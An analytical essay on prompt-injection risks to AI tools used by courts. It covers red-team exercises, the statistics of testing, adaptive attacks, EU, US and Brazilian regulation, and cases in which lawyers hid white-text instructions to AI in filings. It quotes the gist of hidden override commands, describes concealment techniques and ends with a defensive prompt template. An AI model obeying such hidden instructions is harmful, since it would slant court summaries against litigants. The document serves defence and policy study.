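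*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, examines whether organisers treat the public as people to protect or as a resource to use. If the court recruits former litigants, it should pay them and let them help choose which harms to test for. It should not recruit anyone with a case in progress, because they would learn how to influence the tool. Tenants' associations and domestic violence charities could suggest suitable people.

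Having more testers also helps. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto told CyberScoop at DEF CON in 2023 that even a company with a large in-house testing team needs many outsiders with varied backgrounds. A court can't assemble thousands of hackers, but it could share a team with other courts that use the same product.

### Public exercises from 2024 to 2026

An exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia, tried out one way of recruiting a varied team. The non-profit Humane Intelligence first held an online qualifying round as part of the NIST pilot, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams, which attacked office software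 from four companies. The teams also had to judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for testers. *Red Teaming 2*, one participant's account, describes attacks on chatbots, a system that retrieved documents and one that generated video avatars.

The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED. Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. Testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use. NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration,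 and NIST declined to comment. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how many attempts the 139 successes took, or how serious most of them were.

Singapore has published much more about its exercises. The first, in 2024, tested language models for stereotypes. In January 2026 it instead tested whole applications for leaks of confidential data. More than 80 people from 14 countries took part, including linguists and sociologists as well as security specialists. They had three hours to extract secret phrases from seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a language of their region. Only six participants solved every challenge in both languages.

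| Type of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting gaps in how the system understands a language | 48% | 59% |
| Disguising or encoding the text | 22% | 53% |
| Using social or cultural pressure | 38% | 26% |
| Giving the system a task that displaces its rules | 46% | 47% |

IMDA calculated these rates from all attempts. They are probably higher than a court would see, because the organisers built the applications to be breakable and used fairly small models. The gap between languages is more instructive. An earlier summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), describes an application that withstood 58 techniques over more than an hour in English, but revealed its secret at the first simple question in Khmer. Immigration courts receive evidence in dozens of languages, so a team that tests only in English could miss the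 easiest attacks. The DEF CON contest with the demanding judges accepted only English submissions, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean.

American government testing in 2026 has had a different aim. A voluntary framework gives officials 30 days to examine new models before release and test how well they break into computers, The Spectator reports. Such tests give little indication of whether a litigant could fool a model. The rules are also secret, which smaller AI companies resent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

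Brazil's plans are closer to what courts need. According to a technical note from the National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2026), the judiciary's national AI committee issued an opinion on hidden instructions and other attacks in May 2026, after receiving a preliminary study for an "adversarial security programme" covering AI throughout the courts. The Council has since approved the note, which names the programme PROSEG-IA. If the programme leads to red-team exercises on tools such as Galileu, Brazilian courts will learn how their own systems handle real filings, which they cannot infer from attacks on travel planners and television guides.

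## What a passed test proves, and what the law requires

Suppose the imaginary court's red team attacks the summary tool for two weeks and never gets a hidden instruction to work. The managers would like to conclude that the tool is safe to use. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The testers tried the attack routes that matter.
2. They were as able as real attackers.
3. They tested the system that the court will actually use.
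4. They tried often enough to expose any serious weakness.
5. So real attackers will rarely succeed, and the court can accept the harm from the few who do.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and a report that says only "no successful attacks" supports none of them.

### The testers and the system they tested

A clean result on one route of attack is no evidence about another, and testers who are short of time go for whatever breaks most easily. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude. Crowds of testers with a fixed time limit kept returning to the areas where they could easily get harmful answers, and may have left harder ones untested. The court's testers might likewise spend both weeks on instructions in new filings, which are quick to write, and never try an annex that the tool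 retrieves weeks later. Majumdar and colleagues add that most AI experts don't consider insiders.

Feffer and colleagues also list questions for people planning such exercises, including whether the testers' resources realistically match the attacker's. The court's testers have two weeks, but a firm that files hundreds of eviction claims a year can experiment for as long as it stays in business. Attackers will also have better AI next year than the testers have now. But professional testers are far more skilled than most litigants, so their failure is fairly good evidence that a tenant without a lawyer would fail too.

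The third premise can be true on the day of the test and false a month later. The supplier may replace the language model, and the court retrains its classifier every three months. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading a "significant modification", and its definition includes changes in how people use a system. If clerks opened every filing during the test but now trust the summaries, the result no longer holds, even though the software is the same.

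### What 300 clean trials show

The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is a 95% upper bound on the success rate, which after 300 clean trials is 3/300, or 1%. A tool that fails once in 100 attacks would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower than 1%, or even zero, but there is no way to tell from this test.

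The court had guessed that an instruction in a landlord's annex works 5% of the time, so 20 attempts a year would harm one household. If testers run the whole route 300 times, including the clerk, and it never works, the expected harm falls to at most 20 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.2 households a year. The route then drops from first place in the court's ranking to joint third.

The same result is much less reassuring when many courts share the tool. The imaginary court receives about 100,000 filings a year, so ten courts of its size would receive a million. The table shows how many successful attacks a year would still be compatible with a clean test, depending on how many filings contain an attack.

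| Clean trials | Upper bound on success rate | Successes a year if 1 filing in 1,000 contains an attack | Successes a year if 1 filing in 100 contains an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50 | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 |

Software can run 30,000 trials on the model alone, but clerks can't review 30,000 test summaries. The court can therefore get a tight bound for the model but only a loose one for the whole system, and the whole system is what matters to the tenant.

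Testers can also easily overstate n. If they write 30 instructions and try each one in ten filings, they have 300 results, but the ten results for any one instruction will tend to be the same. If they were always the same, the testers would have only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10%. If reviewers recognise only half of the slanted summaries, the bound after 300 trials doubles to 2%. When testers find a flaw and the court repairs it, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials were on a different system.

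An instruction that works on the model will probably work in all ten courts on the same day, whereas a lie that fools one clerk may not fool the next. That difference is a reason to demand this kind of proof for the model, even though no court demands it from its clerks, who also make mistakes and whom litigants also deceive. If only individual errors mattered, it would be fair to object to the different treatment.

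### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound assumes that real attacks are like a random sample from the test, and that each attempt is independent of the one before. Neither assumption holds for an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that prompts in a fixed test set never change, whereas an attacker who reads the system's response and revises the next attempt can find out where the defence fails. The imaginary court makes this easy by sending every summary to the parties.

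Suppose that one wording in 100 gets past the tool, so a random test measures a success rate of 1%. A lawyer who tries a new random wording in each of 100 filings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and a better chance if the failures help the lawyer choose the next wording. The lawyer then uses the successful wording every time. If this happens in March and other lawyers copy the wording, most of the attacks in the rest of the year could succeed. With 1,000 attacks a year, that would mean hundreds of successes instead of the ten in the table.

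The court may not see an attacker's failed attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a setting in which the attacker refines an attack on one AI agent and then uses it on another without further practice. If the court's product runs on the same model as other products, an attacker could practise on one of those in private.

The best evidence on adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers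 also held an online competition in which over 500 participants found successful attacks for every scenario, including the ones used to test fixed attacks, all of which failed.

Two of the 12 defences resemble measures a court might try. One marks the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it, and the other repeats the user's instruction after the untrusted document. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Even if a court had calculated its upper bound correctly from the fixed attacks, that bound could have been too low by a factor of nearly 100.

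Similarly, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* cites a study whose attacks got past all eight of the defences it tested. Those defences were meant to stop instructions planted in material that an AI system reads. Researchers who studied attacks on image classifiers learned years ago to test defences against attackers who know about them. Nasr and colleagues say that language-model defences are now tested less well than defences in that field were a decade ago.

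These results don't show that a litigant would succeed 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some settings, access to the inside of the model. They also attacked each defence separately, whereas a court would combine several and have a clerk check the output. They studied whether a defence can be broken at all, and deliberately not how hard it is to break. A court also needs to know the difficulty, because it affects how many people will try.

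However, adaptive attacks may not take much effort. The attackers in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* get at most ten rounds of practice. *A Layered Input-Output Defense* uses a second language model to revise the attacks, which requires only the ability to send prompts and read replies.

A fixed test is therefore best used to reject tools. A tool that fails is not ready, and one that passes should go on to testers who can adapt their attacks. Their result is hard to express as a percentage, because their attempts are not independent. Reporting the effort would be more informative, for example "four testers who saw every summary found nothing in 80 hours" or "the first success took six hours". The court can use these figures directly when it estimates the effort an attack would take.

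### The charge of security theatre

In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues accused AI red-teaming of being security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them. Companies and governments were then offering red-teaming as an answer to many different worries about generative AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned it eight times and defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", but did not say who should be on the team, what resources they should have or whether red-teaming was enough by itself.

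The six exercises differed on all these points. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of them, and released a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, from only one. They had no common standard for what to report. An outsider who reads that a company "red-teamed" its model can't tell whether the testing lasted an afternoon or six months.

Feffer and colleagues call red-teaming a valuable idea and accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but they object to its use as a catch-all reply to regulators. They acknowledge that their evidence covers only what companies chose to disclose, and that companies may test much more thoroughly than their disclosures show.

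Later writers have defended red-teaming by narrowing what they expect of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge a "healthy dose of skepticism" about whether AI red-teaming works, and answer it with Microsoft's experience of attacking complete products as a real attacker would. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming a small part of a larger set of tools. They compare it to the acceptance tests that customers run on new software, which never anticipate every problem, and conclude that monitoring must continue after launch.

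The best reply to the charge is that a single successful attack proves that a flaw exists, however narrow the exercise or inexperienced the testers, while no number of failed attacks proves that there is none. If someone gets the wife's address out of a summary on the first afternoon, the court has learned of an important flaw and can act on it. An exercise can therefore be excellent at finding flaws and still be worthless as proof that a system has none. It becomes theatre when an agency presents it as that proof.

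A test is also theatre if no result could have changed the agency's decision. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers decide what level of risk is acceptable before the exercise, and afterwards name the person responsible for repairs. The court could decide in advance to keep the tool switched off if any tester obtains a confidential address. If the court also stops the tool from retrieving confidential documents, testers need to check only that an ordinary access rule works, not that a language model will resist every possible prompt.

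### The EU's thresholds without numbers

Legislators could state how much testing is enough, and the EU's AI Act comes closest to doing so in its rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online text of the provision as it stood in July 2026, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before a system goes on the market or into service. Providers therefore can't choose a threshold to fit the results. But the article gives no figures. The thresholds must be "appropriate" to the system's purpose, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

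Article 15 of the EU AI Act has a similar gap. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of ways to measure accuracy and robustness. One paragraph covers errors and faults, and another covers attempts to manipulate the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness, the second of which often concerns data that differ from what the developers expected. A court that tested its tool only on bad scans would have evidence only of non-adversarial robustness.

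Article 15 lists data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. It doesn't name prompt injection, but "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" seems broad enough to include it. The article also refers to manipulation by "unauthorised third parties". A litigant is authorised to file documents but not to change what the court's tool writes about them, so hiding an instruction in a filing probably counts as unauthorised manipulation.

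Neither article explicitly requires the attackers in a test to adapt. A provider could set a threshold of 1%, pass a test that uses a fixed set of attacks, and plausibly claim to have complied. Technical standards could close this gap, because the Act presumes that systems conforming to the EU's harmonised standards meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others.

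The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules themselves. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. A European police force that buys a face recognition system today can ask for the test results that Article 9 describes, but the supplier has no duty under that article to produce them until December 2027.

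### American and British rules

The main American rules are already in force. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a Biden-era version in April 2025, binds federal agencies (Friedler and Selbst, 2025, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*), but not state courts such as the one in Los Angeles. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country.

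Agencies must test high-impact AI systems before using them, complete an impact assessment that someone outside the development team has reviewed, and keep monitoring performance and security. They had a year, until April 2026, to document these steps, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model may test it by sending queries and studying the answers. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

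OMB lists "the adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" among the sources of risk, but its minimum practices do not require anyone to test a system by attacking it. Tests must reflect "expected real-world outcomes". An agency that expects fraud could read this as including attacks, but another agency could comply with an ordinary accuracy test. A later memorandum, from December 2025, covers "unbiased AI" principles in government purchasing instead, according to Digital Policy Alert.

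Friedler and Selbst defend this generality. The same document has to cover software that detects invasive bullfrogs and software that estimates a veteran's risk of suicide, so OMB leaves the details to agencies that know their own work. Friedler and Selbst also note that the duty to comply or stop survived a change of president, even though the new administration gave much less priority to bias and equity. The variety of uses is a convincing reason not to set a single numerical threshold, but a weaker reason to leave out adversarial testing altogether. OMB could require adversarial testing of any system that processes material from people with a stake in the result, and still let each agency decide how to do it.

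The British guidance described earlier starts from the likely attackers, which helps a department decide what to test. An American agency has to work out what to test on its own. But the British guidance doesn't specify how many successful attacks a department should tolerate.

### Brazil's three levels

Brazil's Resolution 615/2025 puts most of its demands on high-risk tools. Before such a tool goes into use, the CNJ requires measures such as representative test data and, where technically possible, automatic logs that can reveal malicious use. The court must also carry out an impact assessment, with regular audits, and publish the conclusions. The resolution leaves the audit method to the judiciary's national AI committee. Supervised tools for summarising and drafting, such as Galileu, count as low risk and are subject to the lightest requirements, which do not include red-teaming.

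The council partly corrected this in June 2026. Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), its technical note on hidden instructions and similar attacks, proposes that courts start with language models and other generative tools that process outside documents, including those that only summarise. These are largely the tools that the resolution calls low risk. The note keeps the official risk classes and adds three levels of maturity for the defences:

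- Initial measures include human supervision, logs, basic checks on the output and a record of what the system is for.
- Recommended measures include separating suspicious content from the rest of a file and linking each answer to its evidence.
- Advanced measures include red-teaming, adaptive tests, measures of robustness and periodic adversarial audits.

The note also warns that overly brief tests can create a false sense of security, and recommends adaptive methods, varied scenarios and regular repetition. It proposes measures to the courts but sets no pass mark. Of the rules compared here, it deals most directly with attackers who learn. However, it places adaptive testing at the level that courts are likely to reach last, so a court could adopt every initial and recommended measure without anyone ever having attacked its tool.

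The council takes a staged approach because it fears that demanding everything at once would strain budgets and lead courts to respond with empty formalities, a worry much like Feffer's. Red-teaming a tool that keeps no logs would also waste effort, because nobody could work out afterwards why an attack succeeded. Still, a court doesn't need an advanced programme to spend a day trying a few obvious attacks on a copy of its system. A successful attack would reveal a fault early and with little effort. But 60 trials without one would still be consistent with a success rate of 5%, so the court should not tell anyone that the tool has passed.

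## Hidden instructions in court filings

Judges began ruling on hidden instructions in 2026, first in Brazil and then in the United States. In the two cases with the fullest public record, the filers used one of the simplest methods, white text on a white page.

### Parauapebas, May 2026

On 12 May 2026 a labour judge in Parauapebas, a city in northern Brazil, fined a worker's two lawyers because their petition contained a hidden instruction to AI, written in white capitals. The worker had sued a man for unregistered employment and claimed R$842,500.87. The defendant never replied, and the judge upheld part of the claim in the same ruling. The fine was 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the Mato Grosso bar association, quotes the instruction, which told any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged,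 regardless of any other instructions.

Accounts differ on who found the hidden text. TRT4, the court that built Galileu, says the tool detected the text, alerted the user and kept the text away from the model. The judge then examined it himself. The court's statement appears in English in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). Sagin writes that the court noticed oddities in the document and revealed the line by changing the font colour. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, says a clerk changed the font colour after Galileu had processed the petition.

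Galileu probably issued an alert and a person then changed the text colour to read the line, which would reconcile these accounts. TRT4 has an interest in praising its own product, but Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, which links to a translation of the ruling, also reports that the system identified the text during the judge's review.

The wording suggests that the lawyers were targeting the other side's AI. In a Brazilian lawsuit, the defendant, not the judge, contests a petition and challenges its documents. The line makes most sense as a trap for a defence lawyer who pastes the petition into a chatbot and asks for a draft reply. The judge didn't have to decide whose AI was the target, and found that the lawyers wanted to influence any AI used "by the opposing party or by the court itself". Galileu processed the line because it works from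 the same file.

A litigant can use a filing to attack an opponent's AI, which the court can neither test nor repair. The twelve routes against the imaginary court tool don't include this attack. People who defend themselves with a free chatbot are probably the most exposed. It would also help them to follow Sagin's advice to lawyers, which is to select everything in the PDF, paste it into a plain text editor, and look for lines that weren't visible on the page.

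The defendant never replied, so no AI had drafted a defence and the line harmed nobody. The judge held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the petition. He considered the lack of harm only when setting the fine, which was 10%, half the legal maximum. Brazilian law normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, but he ruled that this protection covers lawyers who are defending a client and does not extend to sabotage. He didn't fine the worker they represented, because clients don't draft petitions.

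### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, August 2026

Matthew Elliott was suing a weight-loss company in the Connecticut Superior Court without a lawyer. The chief clerk had refused his request to declare the company in default. On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion containing hidden instructions for any AI model reading it to agree with the motion and help reverse the clerk's refusal. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the hidden text from the court's decision. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, found the text in the court's public files, in white three-point type.

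Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reading the docket on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). White letters leave no ink on a printed page but still take up room, so a careful reader can see a gap. Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself. Elliott then hid a line of nonsense in another filing, and on the morning of the hearing he filed a hidden greeting and link to a cartoon clip. He told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI and that the later messages were jokes, but Spader did not believe him.

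The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction could not have affected a ruling. Like the judge in Parauapebas, Spader punished the attempt. Berman (2026) quotes his reasons at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule requiring people to verify AI output used in filings, but Spader observed that such a rule doesn't cover someone who tampers with an AI tool's input. He relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He also cited a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. The Parauapebas judge similarly relied on general duties of good faith, so neither court needed a new law.

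Spader compared the hidden text to a private word with the judge, which the other side can't hear or answer. He added that Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI in visible text. Because his reasoning depends heavily on the text being hidden, it is unclear how he would treat a command to an AI system printed in black type deep in an annex.

On 6 August he withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically but let him continue the case on paper. He called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. Paper filing also removes hidden white text, because when a clerk scans a printed page, the new file contains only what is visible on the paper. Bush and Gray believe the ruling is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

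### Later cases in Brazil

In June 2026 the bar association of Rondônia, a state in the Amazon, provisionally suspended a lawyer after a judge reported hidden commands in a petition. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the association's president acted before the court's formal notice arrived because the facts were serious and the case had drawn publicity. The council still had to confirm the suspension. In July a labour court in Bahia fined a lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden prompt, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

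The practice also reached Brazil's Supreme Court, where Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection, Maia (2026) reported on 1 October in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*. The lawyer's client was accused over the 8 January 2023 attack on government buildings. Moraes also informed the bar and ordered immediate compliance with a non-prosecution agreement in the case, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto em petição ao STF* (2026).

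So far the penalties follow no common scale. Of the two fines with published amounts, one is almost 17 times the other. Elliott paid nothing, and the Rondônia lawyer temporarily lost the right to work.

The largest number comes from the Superior Court of Justice, which has the last word on most non-constitutional questions of federal law. It found hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, 11 November). Luis Felipe Salomão, one of its judges, said all the systems in daily use have barriers against this kind of fraud.

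### Frequency and success

These cases show that people try the attack, including some lawyers, who risk their careers by doing so. The cases are a poor guide to how often it happens.

To turn 40 filings into a rate, one has to know how many files the court searched. If it searched 400,000, then one in 10,000 contained a hidden command. If it searched 4,000, one in 100 did. The share of hidden commands that the search can catch matters as well:

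actual number = number found ÷ share that the search catches

A search that catches 90% of them would imply about 44 affected filings, and one that catches 10% would imply 400.

Courts are likely to catch the clumsiest attackers first. Lerer warns about instructions hidden in a file's metadata (information stored about the file) or in zero-width characters, which stay invisible even if the font colour is changed. Sagin considers invisible characters easy to detect with simple tools. Both can be right, since the tools help only courts that use them. The run of cases since May may also reflect more searching, because judges knew what to look for after Parauapebas.

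The decisions are even less informative about how often attacks succeed. In Parauapebas, the tool withheld the text from the model and there was no defence lawyer to mislead, and in Connecticut there was no AI for the instructions to affect. But a successful attack would produce a plausible summary that nobody questions, so it would never lead to a ruling on prompt injection. The absence of known successes therefore doesn't show whether attacks usually fail or usually work.

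Courts could get a better estimate by searching old files. Codex, the national store of case files, holds its documents as plain text, and Sagin thinks any future audit could easily find hidden instructions in it. However, plain text contains no colours, so a search of Codex could find sentences addressed to an AI but would not show which were invisible on the page. A random sample of the original files would be more informative. If a reliable scanner checked 30,000 of them and found nothing, the 3/n rule would put the rate at no more than one in 10,000.

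### Experiments on documents

Some lawyers have tested commercial AI models with hidden text. According to Techdirt, some models quickly detected and flagged it, but others did not.

Larger experiments come from academic publishing, where authors have hidden instructions in their papers in case a reviewer asks an AI to write the review. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) used a range of language models to generate about 1,000 reviews of papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. Very simple injections raised the share of favourable recommendations to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time even without an injection, so their rates could rise only slightly.

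Theocharopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid the same instruction in four languages in about 500 accepted papers. The instruction changed scores and decisions substantially in English, Japanese and Chinese, but had little or no effect in Arabic. The results of Singapore's red-team exercise were mostly the opposite, so a court can't assume that a less common language is either safer or more dangerous, and Brazilian courts would have to run the test in Portuguese.

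Both experiments measure how often a model obeys hidden text it receives, which is only one part of the court's estimate for the annex. It is also easier to tell whether the hidden text worked when the output is a review that ends in a score. Court summaries have no score, so testers have to decide beforehand what counts as a slanted summary.

### The National Council of Justice's defence

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) approved *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling. In the note, the council argues that security in a court begins with how software reads a file, before any of it reaches a model.

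To see how the stages work, suppose the landlord files a 40-page annex containing two instructions to leave out the eviction date. One is in white letters on page 12, and the other is in ordinary black type in a picture caption on page 31.

**Separating visible from suspicious text.** The council wants text-extraction software to keep details such as the size and colour of the letters, their contrast with the background, their position and layer on the page, and whether anything covers them. The software can then separate text a reader would normally see from suspicious text, such as tiny or white letters, comments and text outside the page. Under this rule, the software withholds the white line on page 12 from the model but passes on the caption.

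The council wants court software to store suspicious text rather than delete it silently, and to record the page number and the reason for withholding it, so that a person can review the text and use it as evidence. CIJMG, by contrast, suggests filters that remove hidden text and metadata. Sagin describes a 2025 note from the state court of Rondônia that recommends converting documents to plain text. On its own, that step would weaken the defence, because conversion removes the colour difference between hidden white text and visible black text.

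The council would also prefer the court to sort files with a system separate from the tool that writes the answers. That way, an instruction that the language model wrongly follows can't change how the court sorts the next file.

**Treating filings as untrusted data.** The system puts the visible text between markers in the prompt, identifies its source, and presents it as material for the model to analyse. This labels the caption on page 31 as a party's words, but the model may still follow it. Attacks by Nasr and colleagues on a similar defence showed that this can happen, so the court also needs the later stages.

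The council recommends restricting each tool's output to a fixed format, which it calls a response contract. A summary would have fields for the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the relevant documents, the disputed points and any uncertainties, preferably with a page reference for each. A classifier would give its suggested category, its confidence, the evidence it used and the alternatives. Software outside the model then checks the format and blocks or flags prohibited content.

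For each incident, the council wants a record of the original document, the versions of the model and of the court's standing instruction, the inputs and outputs, the filters that were triggered, and the user who made the request. Engineers can then rerun the prompt with and without the landlord's annex. If the eviction date appears in 97 of 100 summaries without the annex but only 40 of 100 with it, the annex is almost certainly causing the omissions.

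### Why filters miss a slanted summary

The council distinguishes leaks from manipulated behaviour. A filter is good at stopping leaks because the court knows beforehand what must never appear, such as passwords, confidential identifiers or passages from its standing instruction. It can't list every way in which a summary might mislead. Suppose the tool writes this about the tenant's request:

*The tenant asks the court to suspend the eviction and argues that the landlord's notice arrived late. The landlord disputes this.*

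Both sentences are true and sound impartial. Neither contains a forbidden word, so a filter for prohibited content finds nothing. But the summary leaves out that the bailiffs are coming on Friday.

The fixed format helps here because an omission can leave a visible gap. The council's example for summaries has no field for deadlines, but the imaginary court could add one. If the model then wrote "none", software could search the tenant's filing for dates and warn the clerk if it found any. Page references help a clerk check the facts in the summary, but they don't help with missing ones. Slanted emphasis is even harder to detect, because a model could fill in every field correctly and still describe the landlord's evidence in four sentences and the tenant's in one.

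### Testing the document pipeline

A red team that types instructions straight into a model skips the software that reads the files. The council therefore wants its adversarial audits to cover the whole document pipeline, meaning every step from the uploaded file to the prompt. Its proposed test files include:

- PDFs with tiny or low-contrast text, invisible layers, overlapping objects, comments and text outside the page
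- metadata containing instructions, and active links
- images that cause text-recognition software to misread them
- malicious documents in the databases from which a tool retrieves information

Auditors should check whether the system keeps the visual details, separates the suspicious text, records its sources and marks documents as untrusted. A court could fail such an audit even with an excellent model. For example, if its extraction software discards colours, the line of white text on page 12 reaches the model as ordinary text.

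The council also wants Sinapses, the judiciary's national AI platform, to record whether each tool processes outside documents, whether it separates suspicious text, and what adversarial tests it has undergone. These records would partly compensate for the official risk classes, which don't account for who wrote a tool's input. New contracts should include the security requirements, and suppliers with existing contracts would have time to adapt.

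Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino go further in *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, treating a failure to detect injections as a breach of the council's Resolution 615. That seems too strict if it applies to every missed injection, because no scanner catches them all, but it is more convincing for a court that never checked for them.

### Innocent hidden text and false alarms

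Most hidden text in court files is probably harmless. Wermelinger (2025), in *Invisible Ink*, a presentation by a PDF software engineer, calls invisible content in PDFs "omnipresent". Besides the searchable layer in scans and the picture descriptions for blind readers, there are several other common causes:

- Metadata records the author's name, the program and the editing dates.
- Someone who draws a black bar over a name often leaves the name in the file underneath.
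- Electronic signature services can use white marker text to find the place for a signature.
- Lawyers reuse old documents, and a template may contain leftover text that nobody can see.

If a redaction fails and the court's software copies a wife's confidential address from under the black bar into an alert sent to both parties, the court reveals to her husband where she lives. Alerts that quote hidden text should therefore go to a clerk first.

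Even a very accurate scanner produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that courts scan a million filings, and that the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones and catches 90% of hidden instructions. The number of false alarms is then about 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. The chance that any one alarm is correct depends on how many filings contain an attack:

| Filings with a hidden instruction | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
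|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (10) | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (100) | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 (1,000) | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Scanning is still worthwhile. If a clerk takes two minutes to read each flagged passage, 1,000 false alarms take about 33 hours to check, spread across all the courts that received the million filings. But an alarm is far too weak as evidence to justify a fine before somebody has read the text.

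A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is realistic for a detector that looks for hidden commands. Murray's *PhantomLint* (2025), one such detector, had a rate of about 0.092% on 3,402 documents, including research papers, CVs and theses. That is about three false alarms, so the true rate could easily be half or double that, and court files with many scanned pages and redactions may be harder to check. A detector that reported all invisible text, regardless of content, would flag a large share of ordinary scanned documents.

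### When the AI drafts the penalty

CIJMG's advice to judges includes a template they can add to their prompts when they ask an AI to draft a decision. Under the template, the AI must ignore commands from the parties and report any injection before it shows the draft. The report must give the names and identity numbers of the party and the lawyer, the document, the full text of the command, and whether the AI obeyed it. The AI must then write a separate chapter that condemns the party for an act against the dignity of justice, imposes the maximum fine, and orders letters to the bar and to prosecutors.

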